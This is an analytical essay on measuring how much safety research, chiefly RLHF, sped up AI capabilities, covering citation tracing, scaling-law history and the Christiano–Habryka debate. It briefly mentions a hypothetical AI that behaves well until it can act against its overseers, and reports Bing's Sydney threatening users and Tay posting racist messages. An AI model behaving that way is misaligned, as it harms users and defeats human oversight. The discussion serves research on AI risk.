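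Three researchers later tried to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies. They described the attempt in a journal article, *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care* (Mason, Green and Grant, 2001), and a longer report, *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003). They easily got a list of important advances by surveying health workers, but got stuck deciding which earlier knowledge had been essential.

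One of the advances was giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth, which helps the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time, but it came into general use only after a meta-analysis combined the results of several trials. By Comroe and Dripps's definition, the statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential knowledge too, and so presumably was much other mathematics. Grant and colleagues found that a looser reading of "essential" set no clear limit on what counted, while a strict one gave every advance the same generic path from basic discovery through animal trials to the clinic. They concluded that nobody could repeat the 1976 study as reported.

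The researchers then switched to tracing citations. For each of five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, gathered everything those papers cited, and kept the most-cited 5%. They repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They warn against reading too much into this result. The medical field and the definitions had changed along with the method, so it doesn't show that the earlier estimate of 62% was wrong for heart and lung medicine. But an estimate that can move this far when the tracing rule changes is a poor basis for assigning credit to a single paper.

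What happened with steroids could easily happen again with the oversight method. Developers might read the paper and do nothing until another group tests the method on a large model two years later. The team's contribution would then depend on whether that group would have run its test without the paper.

### What citations capture

A citation shows that a researcher knew of a paper, but not that they read it or needed its result. People also cite papers to criticise them, to fill in background or to be polite. And they stop citing an idea once everyone knows it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". A technique that becomes a default setting in standard software may be used constantly but hardly ever cited.

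Citations from capability papers to safety papers can be used to estimate how much safety research helps capabilities, but the result depends on how an analyst labels the papers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper presented RLHF as a way to make models follow their users' intentions, and RLHF also made the models much better products. If the analyst labels the paper as safety work, every later paper on building chatbots that cites it counts as a case of safety research helping capabilities, but none of those citations count if it is labeled as capability work. The oversight paper would be just as hard to label because of its two halves.

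Reading the citing papers and counting only those that use the method would give a better measure of adoption among researchers who publish. It would still miss a frontier developer that uses the method but doesn't disclose how it trains its models, and adoption of this kind has the largest effect on when a milestone arrives. A short list of citations is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers ignored the paper, although a long list is decent evidence that someone used the method.

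### How much frontier performance comes from secrets

If secret techniques contributed little to frontier models, the gaps in the public record would matter less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure their contribution from the outside. They collected the training computation and scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the researchers corrected them for random guessing. They then fitted the equation

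ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the score as a fraction and *C* is the training computation. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term is the "secret sauce", and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power turns it into the equivalent factor of computation.

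Shared progress over the period made models 7.5 times as efficient at turning computation into test scores. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computation. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, and estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation. If they are right, secrets matter much less than money and chips, but the data may not be able to settle this, for several reasons.

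Outsiders estimate the computation used by large closed models because the companies don't publish the figures. Any error in one of those estimates carries over into the remainder. The table shows what would happen if GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the computation attributed to it and nothing else in the fitted equation changed.

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds as reported | With a tenth of the computation |
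|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | −0.5 |

In the reported column, GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. It may be, or someone may have overestimated its size. Mertens and colleagues still found computation to be the main driver when they repeated their analysis without the models with estimated figures, but this excluded many of the models most important for studying frontier secrets.

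Using Llama 2 70B as the starting point is a bigger problem, because it came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, a stronger model. Much of the 5,000-fold increase is therefore a gap between two companies' budgets rather than growth at the frontier over time. At 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, computation would have risen about tenfold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. By the equation, a tenfold rise adds 0.79 in log-odds, roughly the same as the 0.7 from shared progress. On those figures, computation would account for about half of the improvement.

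The developer term is also least precise where it would be most useful. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, which converts to a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to about 550 times the efficiency of a small developer. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise.

The developer term also includes things that are not secret, such as good engineering, better data and learning from the outputs of a larger model, some of which companies describe openly. If every leading company had separately discovered a technique and kept it secret, it would be hard to detect in this term, because it would not set any of them apart from its rivals. The sample also excludes reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

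For the oversight team, this means a developer might already have the method. The paper would then add nothing to what that developer can do, although it may help the developer's competitors catch up.

### Discoveries made more than once

Informal arguments that "someone else would have done it" have a long history. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that such advances become more or less inevitable once the surrounding knowledge exists. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, reported on 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas and suggested that all discoveries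 are in principle multiples, and that those that seem to have one discoverer would have had others if the first had not published.

Merton was right that lists of multiple discoveries miss cases, since a researcher who sees their result in somebody else's paper will often drop the project. But the lists make the theory of multiple discovery look better supported than it is, because nobody collected a matching list of discoveries that had only one discoverer. They also count results as the same when they are merely similar, and two similar versions of an oversight method could differ a lot in how much computation they save.

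Multiples would be more useful if someone knew what share of discoveries they make up. Suppose rivals find a given result at a constant average rate of *r* times a year. The expected lead time is then 1/*r* years. If a rival has *d* years in which to finish before hearing about the first discovery, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − e^(−r × d)

If *d* is six months and 10% of results are duplicated, *r* is about 0.21 and the expected lead time is 4.7 years. If 50% are duplicated, the expected lead time is about nine months. So even in a field where one result in ten is duplicated, the typical paper could appear years before someone else would have produced the same result.

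The constant rate is a simplification. A 10% rate of duplication might also mean that competing teams are racing to find a tenth of the results, while only one team is pursuing each of the rest. The average lead time would then describe neither group. The oversight paper's saving could easily belong to the first group, and its method of catching errors to the second.

### Experiments that nobody planned

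Economists have found cases in which something like chance decided who got credit for a result, who could use it, or who was around to work on it. These cases come closer than lists of independent discoveries to showing what would have happened otherwise.

Some of the best evidence on scientific races comes from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until release. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the deposit records to find teams that had independently completed the same structure before the first one became public. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. The winner's lead in these races was short, since the second team had already done most of the work.

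However, the study covers only structures that two teams were working on, so it doesn't measure how common races are. Proteins are also unusual because everybody can see which ones remain unsolved, whereas nobody had a list of missing AI techniques that included rotary encoding. AI researchers could get closer to this kind of evidence if companies kept dated records of internal results and later let outsiders compare them.

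In *Made in Academia* (2018), Michaël Bikard compared pairs of papers that reported the same discovery, one from a university and the other from a company. He identified the pairs by looking for papers that other scientists habitually cite together. Inventors were less likely to cite the university paper in their patents. This is evidence about adoption more than lead time. If frontier engineers have the same habits, a method from a large AI company will spread further than an identical method from a small safety group. So even if somebody else would have published the same method, the effects might have been different.

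Another approach is to study what happens to a research area after a leading scientist dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leading figures had survived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. These newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

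The newcomers took the areas in other directions instead of filling in the missing papers, so a particular result that the dead scientist would have produced may have arrived much later or not at all. The study therefore does not show that everyone is replaceable. A death also removes a person's influence over hiring, funding and peer review, which withholding a paper does not. The study supports a modest conclusion about lead time, namely that a field can keep up its output without a leading figure while producing something different.

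*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) comes closest to measuring a delay. Around 2001, the company Celera had sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project reached them. It charged companies for its data and restricted how people could use it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and the project had done this for all of them by 2003. Williams found about 20–30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes than on genes that had been public from the beginning.

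Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, but the shortfall in research on its genes was still there years later, which counts against the argument that a short lead time makes a paper harmless. Scientists who had started on other genes apparently had little reason to return. An early technique could have a similar advantage in AI if developers build their software and training data around it before an alternative appears. But Williams compared genes with one another. If researchers moved from Celera's genes to public ones, total research may hardly have changed, and only a change in the total would shift the date of a milestone.

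The type of restriction also seems to matter. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research. A patent has to disclose the invention, but Celera's contracts controlled who could see and use the data. Those contracts are closer to what happens when an AI company keeps a method to itself.

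### Who found scaling laws first

Scaling laws are equations that predict how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, training data or computation. They persuaded companies that larger models would be worth the cost, so their history is a good test of what the published record can show about lead time.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in December 2017. They trained models of many sizes for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each case, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. For language modelling the exponent was roughly −0.07, so ten times the data reduced the error by about 15%. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, gave a single formula for error in terms of both model size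 and the amount of data.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues, followed in January 2020. It extended the approach to large transformers and to total training computation. It also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in computation. The earlier rule was wrong partly because OpenAI had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave Chinchilla scaling its name. It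 outperformed Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model with the same computing budget.

Twenty-five months before OpenAI's result, Baidu had published the claim that a language model's error follows a power law. A formula combining model size and data had been public for about four months. OpenAI added evidence on large transformers and a rule for dividing a compute budget. Other groups had most of the ingredients for these additions by late 2019, which suggests that OpenAI was months ahead on them.

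But the history of the correction suggests a longer lead time. Any company with a large computing budget could have checked the rule, and had a strong financial reason to, yet 26 months passed before anyone published a better one. Even an obvious and valuable experiment can therefore go undone for about two years. The 2020 paper may have contributed to the delay by making people think the question was settled. A lead time of between a few months and two years seems defensible for OpenAI's rule. The published record doesn't support a narrower range, and even this one depends on judgement about what other groups would have tried.

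DeepMind's own lead time is even harder to estimate. Everyone could read the corrected rule after March 2022, so nobody can observe when the next group would have found it. The same problem applies to nearly every influential published result. The dates also leave out private work. Another company might have corrected the rule in 2021 and trained its models accordingly without telling anyone, in which case it learned nothing new from DeepMind's paper.

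The papers were not independent of each other, either. OpenAI's paper cites Baidu's, and one of its authors, Dario Amodei, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu some years before. A list of multiples like Ogburn and Thomas's might count the two as separate discoveries, even though the second group knew about the first and built on its work.

Who published a result first is also a poor guide to who acts on it. Baidu's researchers had shown that performance would improve predictably with scale, but their paper did not start a race to build very large language models. In May 2020, four months after its own scaling paper, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which drew the attention of many people who had ignored the scaling curves. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind.

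## Case history: reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often didn't do what users wanted. A request for a summary could produce a list of similar requests, because web pages sometimes contain such lists. OpenAI largely fixed this with RLHF, which several of its researchers had developed for safety reasons. By 2023 RLHF was "the central method" for fine-tuning the leading language models, according to the survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. One of its developers has since publicly debated his critics over how much RLHF sped up AI, with both sides giving numerical estimates.

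### How RLHF works

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further in four steps.

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts which answers people prefer.
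4. The developer trains the first model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The usual formula for the third step is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so if answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Human judgements are expensive, but once the reward model has learned from some tens of thousands of them, it can score millions of answers cheaply.

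In the fourth step, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the score:

r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the model would have given this answer before the fourth step, p_new is the probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.69. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

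A developer could stop after the first step. Much of the argument over RLHF's commercial effect is about how much the other three steps add.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first posted about the idea in 2015. He joined OpenAI in 2017 after a PhD in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He considered using simulated human feedback for the first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive. In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. About 900 of these choices, less than an hour's work, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

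Christiano wanted to move to language models straight away. His colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 using LSTMs, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined that year, started a larger team in 2018. That team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, though Christiano had hoped to reach that point by mid-2018.

When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the results to summaries by much larger models that had only learned by imitation. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Ryan Lowe led the group that put the method into production.

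That group's work became InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon afterwards, predicted that even researchers with no interest in alignment would care about a result like that. It left for future work the question of how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the human preference data.

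ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the backflip.

### Christiano's defence

Eight weeks later, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he still supported the work. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could act against its overseers too quickly for them to respond. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because human judgements cost too much. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection, so that people would start on the harder problems.

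He claims several benefits for the work. Researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. It also gave safety researchers practice turning ideas into working systems.

He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then. He assumed by default that safety research contributes little to total progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed that progress up. The details of a particular case could overturn this assumption, but he thought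 his critics rarely examined them realistically.

He also doubted that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful would do much good. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly, which would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

Some critics also complain that RLHF hides a model's problems and gives developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that a developer who runs into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF then. He took more seriously the objection that the whole approach of training on human judgements can't work. If that were true, most of the benefits he claimed would not be real, but he didn't find the arguments for it convincing.

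In a footnote added long afterwards, he made what he called wild guesses about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that it probably put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He also guessed that he may have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

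### The $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about the bottom line. ChatGPT had just succeeded, and he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that this effect was mostly due to RLHF.

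When Christiano called the $10 billion estimate unreasonable, Habryka explained his reasoning. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on market conditions and products, and that about half of this variation depended on products. Products would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that, which he thought was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far. About a week later, after a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

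These inputs are guesses. One commenter argued that if four big technology companies were each investing $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 extra people, which seemed far too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The commenter suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. But a smaller total would make the same $10 billion a larger proportional increase, so this correction could strengthen the case that ChatGPT mattered.

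Christiano's more general objection was that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer and the earlier release of GPT-3 also affected investment, and crediting each of them on Habryka's scale would add up to far more than the total. Gundlach and colleagues met the same problem when they multiplied the separate gains of techniques that worked together. Commenters pointed out that such a sum can legitimately exceed the total. If a company needed both its founders, removing either one removes the whole company, so their separate effects add up to two companies.

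A single cause can also have a larger effect than Christiano's objection implies. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because their variances add (100 × 10² = 100²), and each would explain only 1% of the variance. Habryka's figure was therefore not absurd, although this doesn't show that it was right.

### What reinforcement learning added to imitation

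Christiano thought the public would have responded very similarly if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on good example dialogues instead of using RLHF. He thought people noticed it because it was a chat assistant that anyone could use, and because they hadn't realised how far language models had come since GPT-3. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, also thought the free and convenient interface was the main reason for the excitement. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed. He had tried to get good dialogue out of an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and found the results unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out.

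OpenAI had released two models that allowed a rough test of this. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people rated most highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who used the models most days thought the big improvement came earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning.

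The answer also depends on what counts as RLHF. The older model's training used human ratings of model outputs, which is half of the RLHF method. If, without RLHF, developers would have trained models to imitate highly rated outputs, the RLHF project may deserve some of the credit for that alternative too.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. A commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation alone, and on that basis Habryka took its behavior as evidence that only RLHF could produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not use reinforcement learning either way and did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

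Judging from Sydney, a better question is how often a chatbot does something terrible. One commenter guessed that RLHF helps only modestly with producing good answers but more with avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well it avoids bad answers. Similarly, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

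Later evidence fits this distinction. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of comparisons. This is decent support for Christiano's claim about imitation, although the base models differed. But the paper reports that the model was less robust than commercial products, and that an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

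An experiment could settle the matter by training one copy of a base model by imitation and another by RLHF at equal cost, putting both behind the same chat interface, and comparing how many users return and how often each copy causes a scandal. OpenAI could have run this experiment in 2022, but nobody has published anything like it. The InstructGPT result is no substitute, because the gain that Davidson and colleagues calculated from it measures how well a model follows instructions, not how many people want to use the model.

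### What developers used next

Developers have since replaced parts of RLHF. Anthropic replaced some of the human judgements with AI judgements based on a written list of rules. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. So the human comparisons seem to have been harder to replace than the reinforcement learning, at least for making a model agreeable to use.

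Reinforcement learning then also became important for improving models' reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model trained without human ratings, using rules that checked its answers. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questions how much of these gains is new ability. Models trained this way solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training could produce solutions the original model didn't reach in any number of attempts tested.

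The estimates in Ho's newsletter post suggest that post-training in general has a large effect, but it is unclear how much of this to credit to the 2017 paper. The later methods don't need human feedback, and reinforcement learning researchers would surely have tried them on language models eventually. But Christiano also writes in his post that Irving's project had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling and working with language models. If that experience brought the later methods forward by even a few months, an estimate based only on ChatGPT misses a large part of RLHF's effect. Dated internal records might show whether this happened, but none are public.

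### Who else would have built it

Developers adopted RLHF, but there is disagreement about when they would have had it, or something as good, without Christiano and his colleagues.

Christiano said RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later." His main example was John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the podcast page *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good.

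Habryka was not persuaded. He guessed that Schulman, who also cared about safety, would have left RLHF alone if Christiano had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial success. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wants to make useful things. Habryka also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

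He said he would be more persuaded by teams with no connection to Christiano. Google's LaMDA is better evidence of this kind than DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and described in September 2022. Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow paper, and DeepMind had co-written the original paper in 2017. In January 2022, LaMDA's developers described collecting human ratings of the model's answers, training it to predict them, and using the predictions to filter out unsafe answers and pick the best of the rest. That is one of the "hackier" alternatives Christiano had in mind, and Google, which had strong reason to want a good chatbot, had it ten months before ChatGPT. Google didn't release LaMDA widely, though, so nobody knows whether the public would have liked it as much as ChatGPT.

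The idea of training on human judgements was also older than OpenAI. Knox and Stone's TAMER system learned from people's live approval and disapproval in 2009. The 2017 paper scaled the idea up, and nobody can now rediscover that step independently.

One commenter in the thread saw a dilemma for Christiano, since his work did no harm but also no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most research has its effect this way. He could have added that safety researchers can use all of the lead time, while only the part after the technique has much commercial value does harm. Suppose that without him someone would have developed RLHF in 2021, a year before it reached that point. Safety researchers would then have gained four years, with almost no commercial acceleration. If someone would have developed it in 2024 instead,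 the commercial acceleration would be two years.

The benefit may have started late as well. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on models with a few billion parameters, but he later judged that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3. He considers this the most compelling argument that RLHF had little impact, because safety researchers could have spent those years on other things and adopted RLHF when somebody else built it.

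### From dollars to weeks

The disagreement shrank quickly once Christiano understood that Habryka was comparing $10 billion with a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. They then tried to convert that increase into a shift in dates.

| Who | What they imagine removing | How much later advanced AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
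| Christiano | A 2–5% increase in investment, for one year only | Less than a week |
| Christiano | A 2–5% increase in total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does. He guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies. He noted that the two estimates weren't enormously far apart.

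These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks if nobody else would have developed it. If, as Christiano believes, imitation would have worked about as well, RLHF's share is a small fraction of one to four weeks.

The effect of the publicity also has a rough upper limit. Christiano thought people would have noticed how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought the excitement forward by 15 weeks and everything else followed in the same order, it could have brought advanced AI forward by at most about 15 weeks. The real figure would be smaller because a lot of progress didn't depend on excitement. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks then looks too high. He could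 reply that GPT-4 would have caused less excitement without a popular chatbot, or that a race is harder to stop when it starts suddenly.

Analysts could use investment records to narrow this further, by comparing Google's and Microsoft's AI spending plans from before November 2022 with what they spent afterwards, and asking the people who changed the budgets why they did so. Rethink Priorities' early 2023 overview lists Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and reports that Google was "recalibrating" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI systems. Neither fact shows what would have happened without ChatGPT. Habryka's $10 billion figure also did not refer to Microsoft's investment, as he expected most of the increase to come from Google's internal budgets and the wider industry.

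### Whether sooner was worse

The two sides made less progress on whether the effects were good or bad. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing leaders, and thought regulation would be harder with both of them racing. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, since large companies often favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and sudden advances might make the public more willing to regulate. Rethink Priorities cites an American survey from February 2023 in which 55% of people wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but the survey doesn't show how much of that support was due to ChatGPT.

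Christiano thought that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week was not very harmful and might even be good, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that an extra week then would have achieved little. He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models in the first place. On that view, much of the blame would shift from RLHF to other work by the same people.

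Nielsen reached the opposite conclusion about RLHF. He admired Christiano's post but thought it only partly acknowledged how much the work would hasten dangerous systems. In his view, practical alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes the same criticism of much alignment work in general. He believes the main danger is the power that very advanced AI will give people, even if it never escapes their control. Someone who holds that view gets little comfort from a technique that makes AI do what its users want, while someone who mainly fears losing control has a reason to welcome it, and more data about ChatGPT wouldn't resolve that difference.

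### Clueless, or just short of measurements?

Christiano and Habryka were about as well placed as anyone to judge the effects of RLHF. Christiano had built the technique, and Habryka had been arguing about its commercial effect for two years before ChatGPT. They still disagreed about how large that effect was. Christiano thought the work was good on balance, while his critics thought it was harmful.

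Uncertainty about the size of the effect seems to reflect missing measurements more than cluelessness. Two people comparing rough figures in a comment thread went from "totally unreasonable" to estimates that differed by a factor of about five, and most of the initial gap came from a misunderstanding about what counted as investment. They had no controlled comparison of RLHF with imitation and no budget records. Both could exist, and either would probably have changed at least one of their estimates. The lead time is harder to estimate, but the record can still rule out some accounts. LaMDA, for example, rules out the possibility that nobody else was using human ratings to improve a chatbot.

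The sign of RLHF's effect, unlike its size, depends on whether an extra month before advanced AI is worth having and on which danger matters most. A speedup of a few days, as Christiano estimates, or a few months, as Habryka does, could be good or bad. Greaves's third condition, that it is unclear how to weigh the reasons on each side, seems to hold here, at least for someone with no settled view on those questions. Someone with a settled view can get an answer. If every week of delay is valuable and RLHF did little for safety, it did harm on either estimate, and measurements would only show how much.

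## Case histories: interpretability findings and step-by-step reasoning

RLHF went from a safety experiment to a product inside one company, so nobody disputes that one led to the other. Influence is harder to trace when a finding passes between groups through published papers. In one well-known case, a study of how language models copy patterns helped a university group design more efficient networks. In another, the practice of having models write out their reasoning, which alignment researchers helped develop, grew into the reasoning models of 2024.

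Some steps in these histories are documented directly by a paper or a released model. Others are claims by people who took part. The rest are guesses, mostly about what would have happened otherwise.

### How a model copies a pattern

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a story mentions Mira Voss, a name that never appeared in the training data, and a later sentence begins with "Mira". A good model predicts "Voss". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) attributes this ability to "induction heads". An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and predicting "Voss" takes two of them. The first labels each token with the token before it, so "Voss" gets the label "Mira". The second, in a later layer, finds the token whose label matches the current token, here "Voss",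 and makes it a more likely prediction.

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, also argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. That is harder to establish than that the heads copy text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance, so it may have had other ways to do the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

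### From a finding to a design

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears in a string of letters, and when it reappears the model has to output the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given pairs such as *a 2, c 4, b 3*, followed by *a*, and has to output *2*.

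Fu and colleagues cited the Anthropic paper's argument that the ability to do such tasks explains most in-context learning. Existing state space models did badly on them, so the team designed a layer, H3, to do them better. When the layer has to recall that *3* follows *b*, one part holds recent tokens, and a multiplication lets the *3* through only if the token before it was *b*. A second part stores the *3*, and another multiplication releases it when *b* appears again.

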